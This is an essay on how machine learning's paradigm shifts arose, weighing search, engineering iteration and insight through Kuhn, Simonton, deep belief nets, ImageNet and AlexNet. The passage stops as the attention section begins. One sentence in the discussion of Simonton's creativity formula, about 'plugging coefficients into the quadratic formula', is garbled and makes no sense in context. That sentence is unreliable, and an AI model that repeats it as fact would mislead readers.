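# How the major paradigm shifts in machine learning arose: search, engineering iteration and insight

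## The shifts to be explained, and what search, iteration and insight mean

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs get their behaviour from data, whereas older programs got it from rules that a person wrote. It began in the 1950s with Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM, which improved by playing against itself, and Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron at Cornell, a network with a single layer of artificial neurons. Researchers have since changed their basic methods several times. Each change may have come from search (trying many things and keeping what worked), iteration (improving working systems a little at a time) or insight (seeing an old problem in a new way). Most cases mix these, and the mix affects how much of the work AI systems could take over, since a computer can try thousands of variants far more easily than a person can.

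### The minimum of machine learning

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A toy model might predict y as w times x, with w as its only parameter. Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is, called the loss. In this example, the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. If the one training example pairs x = 2 with y = 6, and w starts at 1, the model predicts 2, so the loss is (6 − 2)² = 16.

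Gradient descent then calculates the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes as w changes, and moves w a small step downhill. The slope here is −16, so a step size of 0.05 raises w by 0.8, to 1.8. The prediction becomes 3.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. Further steps bring w close to 3, where the loss is zero.

A neural network does this with many parameters at once, billions in a large language model. It consists of simple units arranged in layers, and a deep network has many layers. Each unit takes a weighted combination of its inputs and passes the result on, and the weights are the parameters. Backpropagation makes gradient descent practical in such a network by working back through the layers from the error at the output, using the chain rule of calculus to get the slope for every weight in one pass. A network's architecture is the set of operations it performs and the way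 they connect.

Researchers compare models on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with an agreed scoring method. They keep the problems out of the training data so that a model cannot succeed by memorising them.

Gradient descent searches for good weights within one model. The dispute is instead about how people came to choose that kind of model or that way of training it.

### Five shifts

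| Approximate date | Older practice | Newer practice | What the newer practice dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s and 1990s | Rules that experts and programmers write by hand | Learning from data | Hand-written rules |
| From 2012 | Kernel methods and other classifiers working on hand-designed features | Deep networks | Hand-designed features |
| From 2017 | Recurrent networks | Transformers | Reading text one step at a time |
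| About 2018 to 2022 | Training a model for each task | Pretraining at scale | A large labelled dataset for every task |
| From 2024 | Imitation of text | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | The need for a human-written solution to copy |

A feature is a measurement that people choose and extract before learning starts, such as "large spots on the liver" in a medical scan. Kernel methods are mathematical techniques that let a fairly simple classifier draw complicated boundaries between categories. A recurrent network processes a sentence in order and keeps a running summary; the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, was the dominant kind. The transformer replaces recurrence with layers of attention, an operation that takes a weighted average of many inputs, using weights computed from the inputs themselves. Pretraining means training a model on a very large general dataset before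 adapting it to particular uses. In reinforcement learning, the model receives rewards for good outcomes, without example answers to copy. An outcome is checkable when, for example, a sum has a known result or a program has to pass a set of tests.

The history was less tidy than the table suggests. In a lecture on it, Mitchell (2026, *Machine Learning*) described successive waves in which perceptrons gave way to programs that learned symbolic descriptions, neural networks returned in the 1980s, and probabilistic methods then displaced neural networks so thoroughly that few people still worked on them by 2012. The shift in the table's second row was therefore a comeback for neural networks.

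The number of shifts also depends on how finely they are divided. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, counts four paradigms: expert systems, machine learning, deep learning and the "general intelligence" of pretrained models. In Dhar's account, each later paradigm relieved a bottleneck in the one before. Expert systems stalled because collaborations to extract an expert's rules could take years, and the resulting systems became brittle as they grew. Learning from data removed that labour, but people still had to design features until deep networks could take raw images and sound as input. Dhar treats the transformer as a component of language models rather than a separate paradigm, which is reasonable because it changed the method far more than it changed the problems or what counted as success.

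### Kuhn's terms, and where they fit badly

The word "paradigm" owes its present use to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) defined paradigms as recognised achievements that "for a time provide model problems and solutions to a community of practitioners". Newton's *Principia* is an example because it gave others worked applications to imitate as well as laws. Research under a settled paradigm is normal science. Kuhn compared it to puzzle-solving, because the researcher expects a solution to exist and knows roughly what one would look like. An anomaly is a result that violates what the paradigm leads researchers to expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, scientists ignore anomalies or explain them away for as long as they can. When enough troublesome ones accumulate, scientists lose confidence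 in the paradigm, and the field is in crisis. A revolution follows if a rival paradigm takes over.

A revolution also changes the standards by which theories are judged. Many people in the seventeenth century faulted Newton's theory of gravity for describing action at a distance without a mechanism. Once physicists had accepted the theory, they did not fault Coulomb's law of electrical attraction for lacking a mechanism too.

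This last part of Kuhn applies well to artificial intelligence. In *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence*, Cristianini applied Kuhn to the turn towards data-driven methods by analysing the contents of the field's longest-running conference series. Cristianini argues that a field conveys its assumptions through its success stories, which show newcomers what good questions and answers look like, so replacing the stories changes the field's goals. A recollection in Mitchell's lecture supports this. Thomas Dietterich, who attended the first machine learning workshop in 1980, remembered that researchers then believed each learning problem had one particular logical expression as its right answer. If a program produced a different expression, they counted it as wrong, even when it fitted the training data equally well. They had no settled notion of a separate test set, whereas a researcher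 today would accept the different expression if it was accurate.

Other parts of Kuhn's scheme fit a benchmark-driven field badly. A result is an anomaly only if some theory is definite enough to rule it out, and machine learning has had few such theories. Mitchell remarks that there is still no real justification for why learning systems generalise as well as they do. Shifts have usually started with a benchmark score instead. When a deep network won an image-recognition contest in 2012, no prediction of the older methods had failed, but they had stopped improving much and the network did better. The two camps also shared a common measure, which Kuhn expected rival paradigms to lack. Geoffrey Hinton, whose group built the winning network, told Mitchell that its most vigorous opponents looked at the results and conceded.

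Another limitation of Kuhn's book is that it discusses technological advance and outside social and economic conditions only in occasional asides, as he acknowledges in the preface. Kuhn thought that adding them would not change his main theses, but that is harder to accept for a field that depends on computer chips and text from the web. Kuhn also had the natural sciences in mind, according to Routledge's reference article on the book, whereas Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, called AI a science of the artificial, whose goal is to build something.

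So a broader definition works better. A paradigm shift is a change in the methods, problems and standards of success that most of a research field takes for granted. The change may or may not come with a crisis.

### Three ways of getting to a new method

Search means generating many candidates by a rule or sweep and keeping those that score best on a measurement, called the evaluator. The search space is the set of candidates the procedure can generate. For example, a script that trains one network with 200 different step sizes and keeps the version with the lowest error is a search.

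Engineering iteration means people changing a working system step by step and keeping each change that helps. It may use the same evaluator as a search, but an engineer chooses the next candidate by looking at the last result, guessing what went wrong and changing that. A few dozen trials may then achieve what would take a blind sweep thousands.

Insight means a new way of representing or posing a problem that someone proposes, with a stated reason, before testing it. This excludes lucky finds that someone explains only afterwards. An idea can count as an insight even if the reason is wrong or the idea fails. Some insights do fail, probably a great many, but few people write about them.

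A result from the 1960s shows why the representation matters. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that a one-layer perceptron cannot compute "exclusive or", the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the perceptron outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The input (0, 0) must give 0, so t cannot be negative. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must each give 1, so w₁ and w₂ both exceed t. Since t is not negative, their sum also exceeds t. But the input (1, 1) must give 0, which requires the sum to be no greater than t. No choice of weights meets all four conditions, so a search over weights fails however long it runs.

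If the unit also receives the product x₁x₂ as a third input, weights of 1, 1 and −2 with a threshold of 0.5 solve the problem. The learning rule and the evaluator are the same as before, but the new description of the input has changed the search space.

### Whether insight is just more search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built some of the first AI programs, would not have accepted a sharp line between search and insight. In a memoir of Newell hosted by the National Academy of Sciences (2024), Simon traced their common interest to the mathematician George Polya, whose teaching gave Newell the idea that "the art of guided search" plays a key part in creative thinking. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) proposed that a theory of problem solving should predict how a solver performs on given tasks and name the processes and mechanisms at work.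 *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (Newell and Simon, 1959), a report for the RAND Corporation, addressed creative thought.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* lists the parts of their picture. A problem space contains every possible configuration in some domain, such as every arrangement of pieces on a chessboard. The solver starts from an initial state and tries to reach a goal state. Operators turn one state into another, and constraints rule some moves out. Since nobody can visit every state, the solver relies on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that steer towards promising regions without guaranteeing a solution. In one heuristic, means-ends analysis, the solver finds a difference between the current state and the goal, then looks for an operator that reduces differences of that kind. On this view, what feels like a flash of insight is just the solver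 recognising a pattern met before and recalling what goes with it.

Simon and colleagues backed the claim with programs. One of them, BACON, looked for regularities in data, such as a quantity that stayed constant or two quantities that had a linear relationship. It recovered Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the time it takes to complete an orbit. The obvious objection is that people had already chosen the relevant data, the quantities to relate and the form of law to look for, and the program could not make those choices. In many scientific problems those choices are the hard part, because the goal and the search space are both unclear at the start.

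A second account, proposed by the psychologist Donald Campbell in 1960, explains insight away differently. It holds that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention. A variation is blind to the extent that its author does not know beforehand how useful it will be. It need not be random, although "blind" is easily misread that way, and Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, admits to having made that mistake in earlier work. An orderly sweep through a grid can be completely blind, and so can a search among very few options. When James Watson tried out how the four DNA bases pair up, for example, there were four combinations and one had to fit, so each had about a one-in-four chance.

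Simonton puts numbers to this. Let p be the probability that an idea comes to mind straight away, u its eventual usefulness, and v the person's prior knowledge of that usefulness, all between 0 and 1. Creativity is then

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v).

An unusual idea (p = 0.1) that turns out very useful (u = 0.9) and began as an informed hunch (v = 0.5) has a creativity score of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41. The opposite of creativity, "sightedness", is s = p × u × v. Plugging coefficients into the quadratic formula scores 1 for sightedness and 0 for creativity. An idea with p = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0.5 is partly guided and partly blind, and scores 0.25 on both scales.

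The formula scores an idea as less creative when its author had good reasons to expect it to work, which is awkward for anyone who wants to credit those reasons. If the author of the same unusual idea has an excellent argument that it will work, v rises to 0.9 and the idea's creativity falls to 0.08. If the author stumbled on it knowing nothing, it would score 0.81. This makes sense if creativity measures how much somebody learns from the test, which is close to what Simonton means by surprise, but the score is little help in explaining what led the person to the idea.

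The psychologist Robert Sternberg went further and called the theory a "conventional religious faith". Simonton concedes that it can look like a tautology because it follows from his definition of creativity, but he argues that it also yields predictions that could fail. Its main weakness for explaining the history of machine learning is its generality. Simonton lists heuristic search, insight, serendipity, tinkering and systematic enumeration as ways to produce blind variations, so the theory cannot be used to determine which of them produced a particular idea.

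Other psychologists hold that changing a representation is a different activity from searching within one. A matchstick puzzle named after George Katona illustrates the difference. Sixteen sticks form five squares, and the solver must move three sticks to leave four squares of the same size. Trying moves is search, whereas the solver changes the representation by noticing that four squares use all sixteen sticks only if no two squares share a side, which changes what to look for. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* models success as an interplay of the two, in which the representation narrows or widens the space that the solver explores. In tests on 168 people, a hint about where to search and a hint towards the new representation each did little for solution rates when given alone. This would be expected if solvers need both, although weak hints would produce the same result.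 In *Problem Solving*, Öllinger and Goel also see limits in the classical search account, but they extend it with a model of insight rather than reject it.

Newell and Simon's side can reply that people also search among representations, so a change of representation is only a move in a bigger space. For exclusive or, a program could try adding products, squares and differences of the inputs until something worked. This is true, and it makes insight much less mysterious. But somebody has to define the bigger space, and its size matters. A person might find the right representation on the second attempt because of an argument, while a program finds it on the ten-thousandth because of a score. Calling both "search" hides the difference that a forecaster most needs to know about.

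### What to ask of each case

We can leave the philosophical dispute open if we ask concrete enough historical questions. How many candidates did the researchers try? Did the candidates come from a rule, a reaction to the last result, or an argument about the problem? Did anyone explain before the test why a candidate should work? Who recognised the result?

These questions are hard to answer from published papers, which seldom list failed attempts. Hindsight is most likely to distort answers to the question about reasons, because people who have succeeded remember having had good grounds. In *The Missing Interdiscipline*, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog surveyed more than 40 historical works on machine learning. They warn that popular histories, which practitioners usually write from their own experience, tend to emphasize the author's own role and can unintentionally spread false claims.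 Mitchell's lecture, which includes interviews, may have the same problems. A dated proposal or an early draft is better evidence than a memory, and a prediction that could have failed is better evidence than any of these.

The answers may also differ between having the idea, making it work and seeing that it matters. Philosophers have long divided discovery in a similar way. In 1840, William Whewell separated the "happy thought" from the labour of developing it and from its verification. Whewell believed that no rule could produce the happy thought, but he did not think it came to just anyone. He described the chance observation as only "the spark which discharges a gun already loaded and pointed". Verification in Whewell's sense depends on evidence, whereas seeing that a result matters also involves other people changing what they do.

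Kuhn's favourite example, the discovery of oxygen, shows how separate these things can be. Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley each obtained oxygen by heating solids. Scheele's work stayed unpublished until after 1777, and Priestley did not identify the gas as a new kind. Antoine Lavoisier saw that it overturned the theory of combustion, but he thought oxygen was a "principle of acidity" and not a chemical element. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn concluded that no single step was "the" discovery.

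A more modest case in machine learning is the decision tree, which classifies an example by applying a series of tests to it. Ross Quinlan told Mitchell that the idea came from Earl Hunt, the psychologist who had supervised his doctorate, and that it stayed at the back of his mind for about fifteen years. He returned to it because of a challenge in a Stanford class to predict wins in a simple chess endgame. His first program was about 95 percent accurate, and by the next year it reached 100 percent. By 2010, in Mitchell's estimate, decision trees were probably among the most widely used commercial methods in the field. Much of the recognition came from companies with data to classify.

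### An invented example

Suppose a group wants a program that names tree species from photographs of single leaves, and its network gets 12 percent of a fixed test set wrong. Over a weekend, the group runs a script that trains 400 versions with different step sizes and numbers of layers. The best version gets 10 percent wrong. The group found this version by search, which means it tested many candidates without needing to predict which would do best, something nobody could have done.

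For the next two months the engineers study the model's mistakes. They correct mislabelled photographs, crop out the backgrounds, and remove a sharpening filter that turned out to increase the error. They reduce the error to 8 percent by iteration, in perhaps thirty trials, each prompted by the one before.

Then one member circulates a page arguing that the network has to learn each species many times over because the leaves lie at every angle. If the program described a leaf by the distance from its centre to its edge, measured all the way round, turning the leaf would only change where the list of distances begins. The member predicts that the gain will be largest on leaves lying sideways. The first attempt has an error of 15 percent, worse than the old system, because long stalks throw off the estimate of the centre. After six repairs the error is 4 percent, and most of the improvement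 is on sideways leaves.

The idea was an insight because the member arrived at a single candidate by argument, and gave a reason and a risky prediction before the test. Making it work took iteration, and a less patient group would have dropped the idea at 15 percent. Suppose hardly anyone reads the group's paper until three years later, when a team sorting seashells has the same problem, borrows the method and wins a contest with it. Recognition would then have come from a benchmark and from strangers who happened to need the method.

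If somebody had copied a switch between raw pixels and edge distances from an old software library into the weekend script without thinking about it, the sweep might have picked edge distances by score alone. Search would then deserve the credit for finding that edge distances work on leaves, though somebody must have thought of them earlier for the library to contain them.

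## The move to deep learning, from its papers and participants

At the end of the 1960s, Minsky and Papert published a proof that a one-layer perceptron cannot compute exclusive or. Nobody then had a good way to train more than one layer, and by Mitchell's account their book all but ended work on perceptrons. The turn to symbolic descriptions followed a year later with a thesis by Patrick Winston, one of Minsky's doctoral students, whose program learned to describe structures such as arches. The loss of interest in neural networks went further than the proof justified. Minsky and Papert were right about the machines that existed, but their proof left open whether deeper networks could escape the limit, and for more than a decade few people worked on that question.

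In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers. Hinton told Mitchell that they had not invented the algorithm, which several groups had found, but had shown that it learned useful representations. His own demonstration used family trees, written as statements that linked one person to another by a relationship. Given the first person and the relationship, the network had to predict the second person. It trained on 104 statements and was tested on 8, and it learned for itself which numbers should represent each person. Computing the gradients correctly doesn't guarantee that following them will produce useful representations, so somebody had to test it by experiment.

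The results then disappointed people. LeCun, who had worked with Hinton in Toronto, built networks that read handwritten digits well enough for banks to process cheques with them, but the approach did poorly on larger and more complex images. Networks with many layers were especially hard to train. In a preface to the reprint of their best-known paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) say that many researchers wrongly concluded that nobody could train a deep network from random starting weights. They write that the networks had needed far more labelled data and hugely more computation. They made that diagnosis in hindsight, and in 2006 Hinton was working on a different problem.

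### Layer-by-layer pretraining

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, wanted a network that could both generate and classify images of handwritten digits. Its hidden units stand for possible causes of an image. Learning requires inferring the likely causes of each image, which is difficult because of an effect called explaining away.

Their example is a house that suddenly jumps. An earthquake or a truck hitting the house could cause this, and each has odds of about 1 in 22,000. The two events are independent beforehand. Once the house has jumped, though, they are no longer independent, because learning that there was an earthquake leaves little reason to think a truck also hit the house. The odds of both happening are about 1 in 485 million. Likewise, in a layer of 500 hidden units, the program can't work out the state of one unit without considering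 the rest, and there are far too many combinations to check.

Hinton and colleagues removed this effect, though most people had assumed that nothing could. They imagined further layers above the first hidden layer that correlate the causes in advance in exactly the opposite way, so that the two sets of correlations cancel. An infinitely deep network with the same weights in every layer has this property, and is mathematically equivalent to a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple two-layer network that Hinton already knew how to train quickly.

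The practical procedure that followed trains one of these machines on the images and freezes its weights. It then passes the images through that machine and trains a second one on the activity of the first one's hidden units. It repeats this for each further layer and finally adjusts the whole stack together. The paper also gives a mathematical argument that each added layer should improve the model. On the standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the finished network got 1.25 percent wrong, compared with 1.4 percent for a support vector machine, the leading kernel method, and 1.5 percent for the best general-purpose backpropagation networks. The lead over the support vector machine was about 15 digits, which can't have converted many people by itself.

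The method became more influential as a way to set the starting weights of ordinary networks. In *Transcript of Nobel Prize Lecture*, Hinton (2024) recalls that his laboratory and those of Yoshua Bengio and LeCun used the stacked machines for this between 2006 and 2011, then trained the networks with backpropagation. (This layer-by-layer pretraining differs from the pretraining of today's language models.) The networks learned faster, and they generalised better because they had done most of their learning without labels. In 2009 two of his students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, beat the existing methods for recognising fragments of speech sounds. Other students took the technique to leading speech groups, and by 2012 Google was using it on Android phones. Speech recognition had therefore begun to change before the famous image contest.

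Supervised training turned out not to need unsupervised pretraining. AlexNet, the network that won that contest, started from small random weights. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton left out pretraining to simplify their experiments, though they wrote that they expected it would help. Other researchers soon found better ways to set the starting weights, and restricted Boltzmann machines dropped out of use. Hinton calls these machines "historical enzymes" because they led researchers from thinking that deep networks would never work to seeing that they could, and then were no longer needed.

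The 2006 work fits the definition of insight very well. The authors had one candidate, which came from a long argument, and they had their reasons before they tested it. But the argument solved a problem about inferring causes, which wasn't what held supervised networks back. A critic in 3:16 AM's *About that Nobel Prize in Physics…* says that Boltzmann machines were not really novel and have little to do with present-day AI. Hinton more or less concedes the second point. He claims that the machines affected what researchers were willing to try, and the speech results are the best evidence for this.

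### ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li had built a set of 9,000 labelled images in 101 categories and noticed that vision programs tended to do better with larger and more varied data. She went on to build ImageNet, though she had no interest in reviving neural networks. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, which draws on her memoir, she became obsessed with an estimate that the average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object when she joined Princeton in January 2007. Schwarz (2025), in *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*, traces the project to Li's meeting with Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist in the neighbouring office. Li took ImageNet's 22,000 categories from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning.

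She also had a stated reason, which was to focus on data while others focused on models. Turing Post quotes her as saying, "Data will redefine how we think about models." A mentor told her that she had taken the idea too far.

Collecting the images took a lot of trial and error. Li first planned to pay undergraduates to do it, but she and her student Jia Deng worked out that this would take more than 18 years. The team also spent a few months trying to get vision software to pick the pictures, then gave up. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a little money, cut the time to two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images in the final set.

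Li presented ImageNet as a conference poster in 2009, then started an annual contest on a subset of 1,000 categories to get people interested. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, with small gains each time, and Li began to wonder whether she had been wrong about the dataset's value.

This was an insight too, and acting on it took years of organising and labelling. Li had evidence for it from her smaller dataset. She didn't foresee which method would prove her right, and has written that most people in her field saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact". *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) describes a similar attitude across machine learning, where most researchers considered deep networks computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant.

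### A year of tuning

Krizhevsky, a graduate student of Hinton's, had read papers in which people trained restricted Boltzmann machines on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that draw video games by doing many small calculations at once. He thought GPUs could also speed up networks with more layers, and he wrote the code to do it. In Quartz's *The inside story of how AI got good enough to dominate Silicon Valley*, his fellow student Ilya Sutskever says he heard about ImageNet in 2011 and realised that Krizhevsky's code "was capable of solving" it. Sutskever calls this realisation highly non-obvious at the time.

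Sutskever believed that neural networks would keep improving as they got more data, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a historian's account for the Computer History Museum. Hinton at first resisted using ImageNet, because its images were labelled and he was more interested in networks that learned without labels. He later told Hsu, "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work".

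Making it work took about a year. Krizhevsky trained the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, changing its settings and training it again. After six months it only matched the best existing methods, and the winning result took another six. The final version took five to six days to train. If Krizhevsky used only that machine, he could have done about 65 runs of that length in a year, or many more by stopping bad ones early or testing on smaller datasets. Even then, he couldn't have searched the possible designs without some idea of which were worth trying.

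*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 650,000 neurons that gets 37.5 percent of the 2010 contest's test images wrong. The abstract on the conference's page instead gives 500,000 neurons and an error of 39.7 percent. That abstract is probably left over from an earlier draft, in which case the group was still improving the design while writing the paper.

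The idea of systematic search was already available. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" cites 2009 work in which Nicolas Pinto and colleagues used a high-throughput method to screen visual models, but it describes no such search in its own experiments. Alex Krizhevsky and his coauthors chose a few constants by checking them on held-out images, and during training they adjusted the step size by hand, dividing it by ten whenever progress stopped.

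### The result and its reception

ImageNet contestants usually report a top-5 error rate, the share of images for which the right label is not among the program's first five choices. In 2012 the Toronto entry had a top-5 error rate of 15.3 percent. The runner-up, which averaged several classifiers that used hand-designed features, had a rate of 26.2 percent.

The winning result came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on all of ImageNet. A single network without that extra training had an error of 18.2 percent on the validation images, and Krizhevsky and colleagues found that validation and test errors hardly differed. Averaging and extra data therefore account for about 3 of the 11 points between first and second place, and a single network would still have won by about 8 points.

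In 2011, before AlexNet, a convolutional network called DanNet won four image-recognition contests. Dan Cireşan and others at Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland had trained it on GPUs. Hsu attributes the muted response to the contests' smaller datasets. This is plausible, but Hinton reviewed Hsu's text and Krizhevsky supplied clarifications, while the acknowledgements name nobody from the Swiss laboratory. DanNet at least shows that Toronto was not alone in combining convolution with GPUs.

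Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence in October 2012, and LeCun afterwards called it a turning point in the history of computer vision. Around the same time, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators. The reviewers objected that it used neural networks and therefore offered no insight into how to design a vision system. They wanted a design that came from understanding the task, and AlexNet's result in the ImageNet contest gave them a reason to stop insisting on that. Most of the field switched to neural networks over the next year or two, though the most successful researchers tended to switch more slowly.

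### The parts of AlexNet

AlexNet has eight layers of adjustable weights and 60 million parameters. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had nearly as many layers, seven, but only 60,000 parameters.

AlexNet's first five layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image and applies the same weights everywhere, on the assumption that an edge or a patch of fur looks much the same wherever it appears. The first layer has 96 kernels with 363 weights each, or about 35,000 weights. If every unit in that layer had a separate weight for every input value, the layer would need about 44 billion weights. Kunihiko Fukushima had published a forerunner of the design in 1980, and by 1988 LeCun was experimenting with convolutional networks on characters he drew with his mouse.

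AlexNet used rectified linear units. The usual way to compute a unit's output from its total input x was a function such as tanh(x), which flattens out as x gets large. At x = 3 its slope is only about 0.01. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes together on the way down through the layers, so the lower layers learn slowly. A rectified linear unit outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 for any positive input. Vinod Nair and Hinton had proposed it in 2010 for restricted Boltzmann machines, so it also came from the line of work that AlexNet left behind. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton thought it the most important of AlexNet's unusual features, and wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without it.

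Krizhevsky trained the network on two GPUs because it didn't fit on one. Each card, an Nvidia GTX 580 sold for gaming, had 3 gigabytes of memory. He put half the kernels on each and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. This workaround had a benefit that nobody seems to have planned. Ioannou (2017) found in *Deep Roots* that splitting the kernels into a moderate number of groups gives a network far fewer parameters at about the same error.

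Two further parts dealt with overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Data augmentation makes extra examples by altering existing ones without changing their correct labels. The group cut patches of 224 by 224 pixels out of images of 256 by 256, and mirrored them. With 32 positions in each direction, with and without mirroring, this gave 2,048 versions of every image. They called data augmentation the easiest and most common remedy for overfitting, and it was already familiar from work on digits. A second form slightly shifts the colours, because an object stays the same object in different light.

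Dropout was the newest part, introduced by Hinton's group that year. During training, it switches off each unit in certain layers with a probability of one half, with a new random choice for every example. A unit then can't rely on particular other units being present, so it has to learn something useful in combination with many different sets of units. At test time all the units are active and the program halves their outputs, which approximates averaging a huge number of different networks. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

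AlexNet also included smaller refinements. Response normalisation makes neighbouring kernels compete, an idea taken from the way real neurons inhibit each other, and resembles a scheme that Kevin Jarrett and colleagues published in 2009. Pooling layers summarise neighbouring outputs, and AlexNet used overlapping neighbourhoods, which most earlier networks did not.

| Component | New in 2012? | Effect that the paper reports |
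|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | No | Removing any one of the middle layers costs about 2 points of top-1 accuracy |
| Rectified linear units | Two years old | A small test network reaches the same training error six times faster |
| Two GPUs | Similar to a 2011 design by Cireşan's group | 1.7 points lower top-1 error than one GPU with half the kernels |
| Response normalisation | A variation | 1.4 points lower |
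| Overlapping pooling | A variation | 0.4 points lower |
| Crops and reflections | No | No figure, but overfitting would have forced much smaller networks |
| Colour shifts | The paper cites no source | More than 1 point lower |
| Dropout | Yes, from the same group | No figure, but substantial overfitting without it |

On the 2010 test images, AlexNet's top-1 error was 37.5 percent, against 45.7 percent for the best published result by anyone else. The gains in the table from the second GPU, normalisation, pooling and colour shifts total about 4.5 points. If they simply add up, which they may not, a network without any of them would have had an error of about 42 percent, still lower than the best other result. The largest single part of the lead therefore came from training a large convolutional network at all, which required ImageNet, fast chips, rectified units and the defences against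 overfitting.

AlexNet came mainly from engineering iteration. Most of its parts were old, and Krizhevsky got them to work together by reacting to one result after another. Several parts had come from insights, and dropout and the rectified unit both had a stated reason behind them. The AI researcher Ali Rahimi has compared deep learning to alchemy, a collection of tricks without systematic analysis. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* reports LeCun's reply that many sciences proceed by trial and error before they have a theory, much as people improved steam engines before anyone wrote down the laws of thermodynamics. Both men describe the work as tinkering, though they disagree about whether that is a reason to worry.

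### How far to trust the memories

If Sutskever had good grounds for his conviction that they would succeed, then the project came from a judgement about data and scale, and the tuning only carried it through. If he was guessing, the project looks more like a lucky bet. The evidence for good grounds is his own statement, made years after the win, and Hsu's account, which relies partly on the same small group. Neither cites a dated proposal. The team kept working for six months without a lead, which suggests that somebody believed in the project, but people also persist with ideas that fail, and journalists rarely report those cases.

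The paper itself is better evidence, because it contains predictions. The authors wrote in 2012 that their results would improve simply with faster GPUs and bigger datasets, and this held up fairly well. By 2015 these networks' error had fallen by a further factor of three, although the authors also credit more layers and "a host of technical advances". Their expectation that unsupervised pretraining would help held up much less well. In the preface they added for the reprint, they give a tidier account, in which learning beats programming given enough data and computation, and they don't mention pretraining. They also call their own result an overdue paradigm shift.

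A recollection deserves more trust when it goes against the speaker's interest. Hinton says that he didn't invent backpropagation. He also admits that he and Terry Sejnowski were completely convinced that the Boltzmann machine, which they devised together, must be how the brain works, and that they expected a Nobel Prize in medicine for it. Their example is a reason to be cautious about treating a scientist's certainty as a sign of being right. The epilogue to the AlexNet paper also gives credit to others, calling Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

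Ananthaswamy, in *Machine Learning's Arc Of History*, points out that many of the field's founders are still alive and working. Historians can therefore check one account against another. For instance, Hinton's memory that the fiercest opponents conceded after looking at the results seems to conflict with Hsu's report that veteran vision researchers in Florence weren't convinced. Both could be true if the concessions came some months later. But the witnesses also have reputations and prizes at stake, and Hinton, Bengio and LeCun themselves wrote the 2015 review in *Nature* that named AlexNet as the catalyst of the revolution.

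DanNet and the speech systems suggest that deep learning would have taken over without this team, perhaps a year or two later, though the question can't be settled from participants' recollections. Other people already had working networks and GPUs, and anyone could download ImageNet.

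## Attention and the transformer, from their papers and participants

Krizhevsky could cut every photograph to the same size before training, but sentences vary in length, and a translation is often longer or shorter than its original. A translation network therefore has to accept and produce any number of words. By 2014 several groups were doing this with two recurrent networks, an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. The encoder passed the decoder only a single list of numbers, which had the same length for every sentence.

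Neural language models represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. Gundersen, in *A History of Large Language Models*, traces this practice to a 2003 paper by Bengio and colleagues. Their network learned a vector for each word, and they expected words with similar uses to get similar vectors. A model trained on a sentence about a cat walking on the sidewalk could then give a sensible probability to the same sentence about a dog. But these networks took weeks to train even on moderately sized datasets, and in 2012 models that counted short sequences of words were still far more common.

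A recurrent encoder reads a sentence one word at a time. It computes each state from the current word and the previous state, hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁), and its last state serves as the summary of the sentence. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) used a translator with such an encoder for comparison in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Its summary contained 1,000 numbers, whether the sentence had five words or fifty. Earlier that year, Cho and others had found that translations got rapidly worse as sentences got longer. In the comparison, one test sentence was about a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The translator with the fixed-size summary got the first half right, then wrote French that meant "based on his state of health".

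### From two cursors to a soft search

Dzmitry Bahdanau came to Bengio's laboratory in Montreal as an intern. According to his account in Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?*, he initially doubted that vectors could represent sequences of words at all. He spent the first part of the internship coding and debugging a translator with Kyunghyun Cho, and once he had a PhD offer, he started looking for a way to avoid the fixed vector.

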